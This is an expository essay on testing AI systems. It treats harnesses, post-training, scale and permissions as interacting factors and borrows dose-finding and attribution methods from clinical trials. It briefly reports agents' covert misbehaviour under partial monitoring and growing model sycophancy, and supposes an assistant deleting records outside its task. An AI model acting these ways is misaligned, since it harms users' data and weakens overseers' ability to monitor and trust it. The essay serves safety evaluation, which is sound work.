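In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with each of seven scaffolds, which they call harnesses, running each combination once on each of 274 general work tasks. No harness was best for all ten models. For nine of the models, the average score was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 higher with the best harness than with the worst. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points.

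To separate an unlucky pairing from a weak model or a weak harness, Yao and colleagues calculate a residual:

residual = score of the pair − model's average − harness's average + overall average

Averaging the published scores gives 52.8 for Qwen across the seven harnesses, 62.5 for the Goose harness across the ten models, and 65.0 overall. If the effects of model and harness were additive, Qwen in Goose would have scored 52.8 + 62.5 − 65.0 = 50.3. It scored 25.9, a residual of −24.4. A developer could not have predicted this shortfall from either average, because Qwen scored 65.1 in its best harness and Goose was close to the best harness for several other models.

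In this experiment, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 between average score and spread. The pattern was weaker for the share of tasks completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score and a small spread, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by nine points between harnesses.

### Two models that swap places

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 22 pairings of model and harness on each of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, the ranking of two leading models depended on the harness. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each model solved.

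| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 points |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 points |

Each configuration had only one scored run per task, so chance affects the results. Treating the 63 tasks as independent draws gives a standard error of about 9 points for the difference between two models in one harness. Claude's lead in OpenHands is smaller than that and could be luck, while GPT's lead in PI is more than three standard errors. The gap between the models shifts by 38 points from OpenHands to PI, with a standard error of about 12. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for that shift, even though these two harnesses are the most extreme pair in the table. The evidence is therefore stronger for an interaction than for a true reversal. A second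 benchmark, TUA-Bench, shows a smaller version of the same pattern, with Claude 4 points ahead in OpenHands and 7 behind in PI. On the third, GPT led in all four harnesses.

Li and colleagues also read matched runs to see why the pairings differed. Much depended on whether the harness returned a failure in a form that the model could use. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that hangs leaves the model waiting with no error to respond to. On two benchmarks, 34 runs ended that way. GPT did well in PI partly because it set its own time limits on most commands. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. That rule ended 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had repeated an edit command without its required content. Kimi scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points.

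These explanations make the interactions easier to understand, but a developer could hardly have predicted them from separate tests of the model and the harness. The interactions could also arise partly because harnesses differ in what they let a model do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Fail*, 2026) reduced that possibility by matching tool permissions and resource budgets across four harnesses, and they tested each harness with four models on six benchmarks. Over 52,168 runs, the ranking of the harnesses still varied with the model and the benchmark.

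A scaffold can also account for a large part of a single headline result. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) is a report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark of interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. These results put the effect of the scaffold at 37 points, but two scores for one model cannot show an interaction.

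### Evidence that rankings can hold

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, found a different result on longer tasks. They gave seven models 36 AI research and development problems, such as improving a model or speeding up a program, with three attempts per problem and 2 to 12 hours per attempt. They first ran every model in the same harness, Claude Code, and then compared it with the models' own harnesses and with open-source ones. In their own harnesses, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code became more consistent from run to run, but their best scores barely changed and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

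The type of task may explain the difference. On these problems, an automatic checker scores each version of the solution, so a model gets usable feedback whichever harness it runs in. The harnesses in the Terminal-Bench runs differed most in feedback. One scaffolding change in the same study did reorder the models. When the researchers let models reuse experience from earlier problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell by 0.017.

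Starace cites further evidence for stability from a comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the rank order held. A stable ranking may be enough for choosing a model, but not for a stopping rule, which depends on absolute rates.

### Models and scaffolds on safety tests

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety rather than task success. It tested the February 2026 versions of six models in each of four configurations and analysed 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, which test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, refusing harmless requests or granting harmful ones, and sycophancy.

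In the direct configuration, the model answers the question without a scaffold. The three scaffolds are ReAct, map-reduce, and a two-agent design in which a critic reviews the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, works on them in separate calls, and combines the results in a final call. The table gives the share of safe answers in the direct configuration and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

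| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| **All models** | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

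On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference. Both effects fell within two points of zero, a margin Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in the answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

Scaffolds can harm individual models even though the scaffold's share is small, because that figure averages over models whose scores move in opposite directions. The clearest case is the sycophancy questions, where map-reduce raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points on average, which is indistinguishable from no change. Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. An evaluator who looked only at the average would have approved a scaffold that made one model much more sycophantic. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all six models alike, and it did so even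 with Opus excluded. That check matters because Gringras had used Opus as the main tool for building the test software.

### How answer format changes the result

Part of the loss from map-reduce came from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the options when it split a question. In a sample of logged calls, only 8 of 423 worker inputs contained any options. Restoring them for 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, Gringras recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none of it for Llama 4.

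In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without. The models also scored higher on bias in the open-ended form (99.2% against 94.3%), but lower on general knowledge (76.2% against 85.4%). A program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others, so some of each gap may come from the marking. The format changed the ranking on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 ranked first with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 ranked first without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

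Format does not explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions, though. Opus was much less sycophantic when it answered without options, so losing the options under map-reduce should have made it less sycophantic, but it became more so. The test that restored the options did not include sycophancy questions, so the cause is unknown.

A new scaffold can change both a model's behaviour and how accurately a developer measures it. Gringras found that using a simple keyword search for refusals instead of the AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings. A stopping event could be mismeasured in the same way if its detector looks for particular words or commands and the new scaffold changes the ones the model uses.

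A follow-up was close to a dose-escalation study of one scaffold component. Gringras added review steps that told the model to check its answer for bias, and tested four versions, from neutral to aggressive, each on 300 questions per model.

| Model | Neutral | Minimal | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 89.7% |
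| Mistral Large 2 | 88.7% | 89.3% | 78.7% | 66.7% |

The aggressive version reduced correct answers in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Models told to look hard for bias tended to reply that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage stated it. Gemini improved slightly before it got worse, so two cautious steps up would not have revealed the drop at the third. The matching instruction about misconceptions raised scores on the misconceptions benchmark, so strengthening a safety measure improved one safety score and worsened another. Gringras presents these figures as descriptive because the analysis departed from the registered plan.

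### Pretraining and post-training

Measuring how scale and post-training interact requires training many models, which is too expensive at the size of commercial systems. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the interaction in chess instead. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples of reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles, whose answers a program can check. Their main experiment covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

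Within the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt follows

R = R₀ + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

where C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the score at a reference amount C₀. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, B. If B were the same for every model, the gains from pretraining and from reinforcement learning would simply add up. Shen and colleagues found that B grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so the two reinforce each other. Suppose B is 4 points for a lightly pretrained model and 8 for a heavily pretrained one. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning then adds 8 points to the first and 16 to the second. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, followed the same pattern.

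If harmful habits learned in post-training scale in the same way, a developer who tested a new reward on a small model would underestimate its effect on a larger one. The chess study can't show whether harmful habits scale this way, because it measured skill and its reward was always correct, unlike the user ratings behind OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Reinforcement learning did not improve every measure of skill. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, the share they solved at least once stayed almost flat as training continued, and sometimes fell slightly. On hard puzzles, training led the model to play good moves it had almost never played before, but it also reinforced some wrong ones.

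Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, followed one model with 30 billion parameters through nine checkpoints of its pretraining. They adapted existing scaffolds so that a model with no post-training could attempt real software repairs. Its success rate rose from 10.2% at the end of the second stage of pretraining to 27.3% at the end of the third. In that third stage, the developers both added records of agents at work to the training data and raised the length of text the model trained on from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. The two later stages raised the length to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens, and added only 2.7 and 0.7 points. These small gains suggest that the agent records caused most of the earlier improvement, but the first increase in length may have mattered more than the later ones. Separating the two effects would require a model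 trained with only one of the changes.

Their comparison of models before and after post-training has a similar flaw. The success rate rose from 34.2% to 49.4% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and from 37.7% to 74.0% for MiMo-V2.5, but the scaffold also changed, because models without post-training cannot follow the standard one. Qin and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive. Another of their tests shows how much the scaffold could matter. On 100 tasks, the Qwen model without post-training succeeded 4.3% of the time when it had to write its actions in one data format and 33.0% of the time in another. That 29-point gap is almost twice the gain that accompanied its post-training.

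Post-training can also tie a model to a particular scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues describe earlier work on Polar, a system that applies reinforcement learning to a model while it runs inside an ordinary harness. The same model's gain ranged from 0.6 to 22.6 points, depending on the harness. They also cite a study in which agents trained with a minimal harness did much worse once their tools changed. For a developer who plans to scale up both post-training and scaffolding, the scaffold used during training is therefore part of the post-training recipe.

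### Permissions

None of these experiments isolates the effect of permissions. Zhang and colleagues held permissions constant, the GAIA study changed the tools together with the loop, and each harness on Terminal-Bench kept its own default tools. A test of that effect would keep the model, its training and its prompts fixed, and change only what the system may do without asking for approval.

Permissions are often nested, so some of their effect on risk can be deduced without measurement. If the programming assistant can read files and its owner then lets it change them too, it can still do everything it could before, so the worst harm it could cause cannot have shrunk. The rate of harm could still fall, because it depends on what the assistant does with its permissions. An assistant told that a person will review each command might propose riskier commands than one told that its commands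 will run immediately.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *SchemeArena* that monitoring only part of what an agent does had mixed effects across models and did not reliably reduce covert misbehaviour. Removing some oversight is one way to raise permissions, so a developer cannot assume that each increase in permissions raises the rate of stopping events.

### Where monotonicity holds and where it fails

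The case for monotonicity differs between the four axes.

- **Scale.** More pretraining went with higher scores in both the chess models and the software-repair checkpoints. These results concern capability, though. A more capable system can do more damage, but it may also make fewer mistakes.
- **Post-training.** There is no fixed direction, because some post-training is meant to make models safer. Even for skill, reinforcement learning in chess raised first-attempt success without reliably raising success over 16 attempts.
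- **Scaffolding.** The assumption fails. Moving from direct answers to map-reduce made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so.
- **Permissions.** The worst possible harm rises with nested permissions. Whether the rate of harm does remains to be measured.

No single order of the two scaffolding configurations fits both Opus and Llama. The right order depends on the model, which is another axis, so a developer can't fix the failure by reordering the scaffolding levels, as they could with a simple reversal.

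Llama 4 was sycophantic 18.8 points more often when it answered directly than when it used map-reduce. A developer who assumes monotonicity and treats map-reduce as riskier because it is more complex could therefore make two mistakes. If the developer tests only map-reduce and accepts the result, monotonicity would allow direct answers to be approved and released without anyone measuring their risk. If the developer starts with direct answers and finds too much sycophancy, an overdose rule like the one used with BOIN would also exclude map-reduce, although it is safer and usable.

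More elaborate designs have the same problem. POCRM considers only orderings that respect monotonicity, so it can list all of them and still miss the true one. PIPE has the same limitation with its contours. Extra observations do not help either method when the correct answer is not among the candidates.

The alternative is to keep the assumption only on the axes where it is credible. If risk rises reliably with scale and permissions but not with the other two, the 16 cells fall into four groups, one for each combination of post-training and scaffolding. The highest cell in each group covers the other three. With a limit of 1 stopping event in 1,000 runs, the minimum number of clean runs depends on how many axes qualify:

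| Axes on which risk reliably rises | Cells to test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 3,000 |
| Three | 2 | 6,000 |
| Two | 4 | 12,000 |
| One | 8 | 24,000 |
| None | 16 | 48,000 |

For common behaviours, a developer can save runs by first checking the assumption that lower cells are safer. About 100 test questions per cell would reveal a difference as large as Llama's with 80% probability. When stopping events are rare, testing the lower cell directly takes fewer runs than checking the assumption. If the lower cell has a rate of 0.2% and the cell above it 0.1%, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 23,500 runs in each cell, while certifying the lower cell directly takes 3,000.

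## Finding which change caused a new behaviour

When a stopping event occurs in a cell with several axes raised, the developer has to decide which axis to lower. Investigators face the same decision when a patient on two drugs has a dose-limiting toxicity, and they often make it by judgement.

### How doctors blame one drug

To judge whether a drug caused a harm, doctors usually consider whether the harm began soon after a dose, whether the drug is known to cause it, whether it faded when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned when the patient restarted. In the exercise trial reported in *Blood Flow–restricted Exercise Does Not Induce a Cross-Transfer of Effect*, the medical director rated an event as definitely related to the treatment only if all four conditions held. An event was probably related if the first three held and the participant's clinical state could not explain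 it.

These checks are harder when a patient takes two drugs. If the patient stops both at once and recovers, either could have caused the harm. Doctors also rarely restart a drug after a life-threatening event just to learn the cause. In the lymphoma trials of idelalisib, lenalidomide and rituximab, the timing suggested that rituximab was the cause, but severe harm continued in the next patients, who did not receive it.

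Placebo groups offer a way to check such judgements, since a placebo contains no drug that could do harm. The conference abstract *Adverse event (AE) attribution in symptom intervention and cancer prevention trials* (2016) cites an analysis of two cancer trials by Hillman and colleagues (2010). Investigators in those trials, who did not know which patients were taking the placebo, had blamed the study drug for about half of the adverse events in the placebo groups. When a patient had the same event at several visits, the rating of its cause changed at least once in about a third of cases.

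Some of these events may have been real effects of taking part in a trial, though not of the drug itself. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* reports that almost half of placebo patients have adverse events attributed to the drug. Its comparison with untreated groups suggests that neither the natural course of illness nor misattribution explains most of them, so the expectation of harm is a likely cause.

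Outside placebo groups, there is usually no way to find out how often doctors correctly judge what caused a side effect. Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues note in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials* that the field has no gold standard for checking these judgements. George, Barata and colleagues call the usual processes "sub-optimal, unreliable, and inefficient" in *Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials*.

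Wrong attributions can change the result of a dose search. Suppose a dose truly causes DLTs in 10% of patients and, independently, 10% have a severe event from their illness that investigators blame on the drug half the time. The recorded DLT rate is then 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. The probability that the 3+3 rule allows escalation falls from 91% to 82%, although the drug is no more toxic.

A developer can easily create an equivalent of a placebo group. Reviewers would read logs from the old and new versions of a system without knowing which was which, and mark the failures they would blame on the new change. The more of the old version's failures they marked, the less their judgement could be trusted, because the old version doesn't include the change.

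### When doctors can attribute only some of the harm

Doctors can attribute some harms more confidently than others, because only one of the drugs can cause them. *Cancer phase I trial design using drug combinations* (Jiménez, Tighiouart and Gasparini, 2017) describes a planned breast cancer trial of Taxotere, a chemotherapy drug, with the diabetes drug metformin. A severe fall in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, could come only from Taxotere, while other harms could come from either drug. The design therefore uses attributions when doctors can make them and works without them otherwise.

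Each patient has one of five outcomes: no DLT, a DLT of unknown cause, or a DLT that doctors attribute to drug A, to drug B or to both. The model combines these outcomes to estimate the curve of combinations at the target rate. The trial then proceeds in pairs of patients:

1. The first two patients receive the lowest dose of both drugs.
2. In each later pair, one patient receives a new dose of drug A, with drug B at a dose from the previous pair. The other receives a new dose of drug B, with drug A held in the same way. The new dose is the one whose estimated risk is closest to the target.
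3. If a DLT in the previous pair was attributable to one drug, the next patient due for a new dose of that drug cannot receive a higher one.
4. The trial stops early if even the lowest combination looks too toxic.

Jiménez and colleagues simulated trials of 40 patients with a target DLT rate of 30%. They counted a combination as correct if its true DLT rate was within 10 percentage points of the target. The table shows results for two of their grids. In both, the true risks came from a different model than the one the design uses.

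| Grid | DLTs that doctors could attribute | Patients with a DLT | Trials in which over 35% of patients had a DLT | Trials in which every recommended combination was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises gently | None | 33.0% | 22.9% | 55.4% |
| Risk rises gently | 40% | 30.6% | 12.9% | 57.6% |
| Risk rises steeply | None | 36.5% | 40.7% | 23.3% |
| Risk rises steeply | 40% | 32.9% | 23.4% | 15.7% |

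Attribution made the trials safer on both grids but made the recommendations less accurate on the steep one. Jiménez and colleagues explain that the design becomes more cautious, so it reaches the limit more slowly. They also simulated doctors getting 10% or even 50% of the attributions wrong, which made no major difference to the results. This suggests that much of the added safety comes from holding back a dose after harm, whether or not the doctors blamed the right drug.

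The model also combines the two drugs' separate risks by Bliss independence and adds an interaction term that can only be small. If drug A alone causes DLTs in 10% of patients and drug B in 15%, the model allows a joint rate between 23.5% and 24.6%. Investigators who used it for a pair like vemurafenib and ipilimumab, whose joint liver damage was probably far greater than the model allows, would have to attribute the excess to one of the drugs. They might then lower the dose of a drug that is fairly safe on its own.

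### Comparing treatment with and without each drug

Random assignment avoids the need for judgement about individual patients. The FDA's *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) is guidance on how companies should show that each drug in a new combination contributes to its benefit. The FDA's website still marked it as a draft in July 2026.

The FDA "highly" recommends a factorial trial where one is feasible. Investigators randomly assign patients to four groups:

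- standard care
- drug A alone
- drug B alone
- both drugs

Comparing the group on both drugs with the group on drug B alone shows what drug A contributes, and comparing it with the group on drug A alone shows what drug B contributes. If earlier evidence shows that one of the drugs is not active alone, a trial with three groups may be enough. An adaptive trial starts with all the groups and drops those that look futile, so fewer patients receive a weaker treatment.

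Companies may sometimes replace a trial group with outside data, for example when the combination is likely to have a very large effect. The outside patients must be comparable, and the company needs detailed records for each of them. The FDA generally treats published averages from earlier trials only as a reason to run a new trial. In its report on the draft, the trade publication *Pink Sheet* quoted Mark Stewart of the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research as saying that factorial trials "continue to be the gold standard". *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that drugmakers and research groups have asked for more detail on how the FDA will judge each drug's contribution.

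The draft excludes safety and dosing, so its comparisons concern benefit. The same comparisons would work equally well for harm, but trials large enough to measure benefit come after investigators have chosen the doses. The choice of outcome also matters. The FDA warns that a drug may help shrink tumours early on but not lengthen survival, or may even shorten it.

AI developers often rely on the equivalent of outside data when they compare a new release with scores from an old evaluation, because the tasks, tools or test software may have changed in between. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test framework for physics agents that records six factors separately: the task, the supporting material supplied with it, the model, the harness, the added tools and the provider that serves the model. If two experiments differ in only one factor, any difference in their results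 beyond chance is due to that factor. Changing only one factor takes care, because adding a tool usually also adds instructions for using it.

### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose the programming assistant deletes records outside its task in 8% of runs after the release that adds a notebook and drops the approval step for database changes. The developer tests the assistant with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

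| | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| **Old scaffolding** | 0% | 0% |
| **New scaffolding** | 0% | 8% |

The behaviour needs both changes. The developer can still ask how much each one contributed, and three common methods give three different answers.

| Method | Credit to scaffolding | Credit to permissions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one change to the old version | 0 points | 0 points | Would this change have caused the behaviour by itself? |
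| Remove one change from the new version | 8 points | 8 points | Would reverting this change stop the behaviour? |
| Shapley values | 4 points | 4 points | How can the 8 points be divided so that the shares add up? |

Ablation usually removes one component at a time. Shapley values average a change's effect over every order in which the developer could have made the changes. If scaffolding and permissions add 8 points together but nothing alone, whichever comes second adds all 8 points, so each gets a Shapley value of (0 + 8)/2 = 4.

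A developer dealing with the incident needs to know what happens when one change is removed. Reverting either the scaffolding or the permissions stops the deletions, so the developer can keep whichever is more useful. The Shapley value of 4 points does not match the deletion rate of any version of the assistant, since all four versions delete records in either 0% or 8% of runs.

Shapley values can also fail to show which changes the developer has to revert. Suppose instead that either change alone causes deletions in 8% of runs, and both together also cause 8%. Adding one change at a time now credits each with 8 points. Removing one at a time credits each with none, because the other still causes the behaviour, so an ablation that did only this would miss both changes. The Shapley values are again 4 points each, but the developer has to revert both changes to stop the deletions.

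How much credit a change deserves also depends on the rest of the system. In one of Menzo and colleagues' experiments, adding tools for symbolic calculation raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 8% to 79%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every trial without the tools, so they could not have raised its score.

Another method is to test every model in every harness and split the variance in scores into parts due to the models, the harnesses and their interaction, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks the harness often matters as much as the model or more. By contrast, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in scientific tasks to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold.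 However, they compared only two scaffolds, and each factor's share of the variance depends on how much the tested options differ.

In the deletion example, the same calculation attributes one third of the variance to scaffolding, one third to permissions and one third to their interaction. A developer who read those shares as causes might conclude that each change does some damage by itself, although neither does.

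### Testing all four axes, or half of the combinations

When all four axes have changed, the developer can choose between several sets of cells. The numbers below assume two levels per axis.

| Plan | Cells |
|---|---|
| The old version, plus each change added alone | 5 |
| The new version, plus each change removed alone | 5 |
| Both of these plans | 10 |
| Half fraction | 8 |
| Full factorial, which Shapley values also require | 16 |

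A full factorial design uses every run to estimate every effect. To measure the effect of scaffolding, the developer compares the eight cells with the new scaffold to the eight with the old one. The developer can use the same 16 cells to estimate the effects of permissions, scale and post-training, and the interactions among the four factors.

A half fraction keeps only eight of the cells, usually those with none, two or four axes raised. If a raised axis is written as +1 and one at its old level as −1, an interaction between two axes compares the cells where the product of their signs is +1 with those where it is −1. The table shows what is lost by dropping the other eight cells. It gives these products for two pairs of axes, along with the deletion rates from the example, assuming that scale and post-training make no difference.

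| Axes raised | Scale × post-training | Scaffolding × permissions | Deletion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | 0% |
| Scale, post-training | +1 | +1 | 0% |
| Scaffolding, permissions | +1 | +1 | 8% |
| All four | +1 | +1 | 8% |
| Scale, scaffolding | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Scale, permissions | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Post-training, scaffolding | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Post-training, permissions | −1 | −1 | 0% |

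The two columns of products are identical, so the difference between the average rate of 4% in the +1 rows and 0% in the −1 rows could come from the interaction of scale with post-training, the interaction of scaffolding with permissions, or a mixture of the two. More runs in these eight cells would not separate them. The cells also cannot separate the interaction of scale with scaffolding from that of post-training with permissions, or the interaction of scale with permissions from that of post-training with scaffolding.

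Raising only scaffolding and permissions produces deletions, and raising only scale and post-training does not, so individual cells are enough to identify the cause here. This comparison works because the behaviour is absent from most cells. If the rate were around 4% in every cell and the developer made 50 runs per cell, each cell's standard error would be almost 3 percentage points, and comparing single cells would be unreliable.

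The half fraction also saves less than it seems to, because it needs the same four trained models as the full factorial and halves only the number of test runs, which are usually much cheaper than training. A developer who already has the four models has little reason to leave out the other eight cells. A developer who suspects a particular pair of axes can test that pair in four cells while holding the other two axes fixed.

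### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that answers from Claude Code, its programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

| Change | Live | Models affected | Purpose | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Answers seemed less intelligent |
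| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to a session | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| System prompt told the model to write less | 16 – 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Fewer words | Worse code |

Only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three was live. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. It quickly ruled out the API, through which other software calls the models, so it could concentrate on the product.

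**Reasoning effort.** Anthropic deliberately lowered the default from high to medium because Opus 4.6 in high mode sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic announced the new default inside the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. It reversed the change after users said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks.

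Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that its reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, a bug cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block, so the model worked with less and less record of its reasons. The repeated clearing also prevented the service from reusing stored text between requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

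The bug appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and it passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was an internal test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. With the relevant code repositories for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

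Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no loss in several weeks of testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one of these, the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it in the 20 April release.

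The ablation gave a usable answer partly because Anthropic ran it on two models. The new instruction and the new model arrived on the same day, so comparing the product before and after 16 April would have mixed their effects. The older model's performance dropped as much as the newer one's, so the instruction lowered performance even without Opus 4.7. The similar drop also makes chance a less likely explanation. This matters when a team runs many evaluations, because 20 evaluations with a 5% false-alarm rate each have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

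Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt. Removing one line shows that the line does harm within the current prompt. Finding out whether it would also have done harm in the old prompt would take a test of the old prompt with only that line added.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model with a broad set of evaluations, continue the ablations, and have more staff use the exact public version. It will also put changes that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and release them gradually.

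A gradual release can also be designed to show which change caused a new behaviour. This is an inference from the factorial trials, not something Anthropic has described. Suppose a developer withholds each change from a random 10% of sessions, with a separate draw for each change. When two changes overlap, 81% of sessions have both, 9% have only the first, 9% have only the second and 1% (10,000 in every million) have neither. The developer can then compare all four groups over the same days instead of matching complaints to dates.

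### Tracing a behaviour through saved checkpoints

A developer can delete a line from a prompt but has no similar way to delete one part of a model's training. However, developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and testing them in order can show when a behaviour first appeared.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints from 30 openly released model histories. They gave each checkpoint a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then disagreed or, in a control version, made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They measured how much more often the model abandoned its first verdict after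 disagreement than after the neutral remark.

The control matters because some checkpoints change their answers without any pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B abandoned its planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark.

The increase in abandoned verdicts appeared at different stages in different models:

- **OLMo-3 7B:** It rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, late in pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions.
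- **Apertus v1 8B:** It stayed low through pretraining, then rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.
- **K2-Horizon 3.7B:** It was already present in the first checkpoint that Huang and Cai measured and showed no trend over 53 checkpoints.

Sycophancy was therefore present before post-training in most of the histories. Post-training raised or lowered it by a median of 11 points. A developer who blamed the latest reward signal for sycophancy in a released model would often be wrong about where it began, although that signal could have made it worse.

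Huang and Cai also studied which questions made a model give way under pressure. They first predicted which questions a released model would give way on from how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure. They then added the checkpoint's responses under pressure and calculated how much of the remaining prediction error this removed. For Tülu-3 8B, adding responses from the checkpoint from its own preference stage, which trains on pairs of answers with the better one marked, removed 85% of the remaining error. Adding responses from a sibling model, trained from the same pretrained model by a different route, removed only 19%.

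Most of the pattern therefore formed during the model's own post-training. The exceptions were models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model predicted their patterns much better. A developer looking for weak points can't substitute a related model. For Tülu-3 70B, the model's own preceding checkpoint identified the most vulnerable questions with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a sibling model.

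This evidence identifies a stage of training but not the cause within it. Any such comparison also favours the last checkpoint before release, because the model has had little time to change since. To confirm that a particular reward or dataset was responsible, the developer would have to repeat the stage without it, more than once if chance differences between training runs are large.

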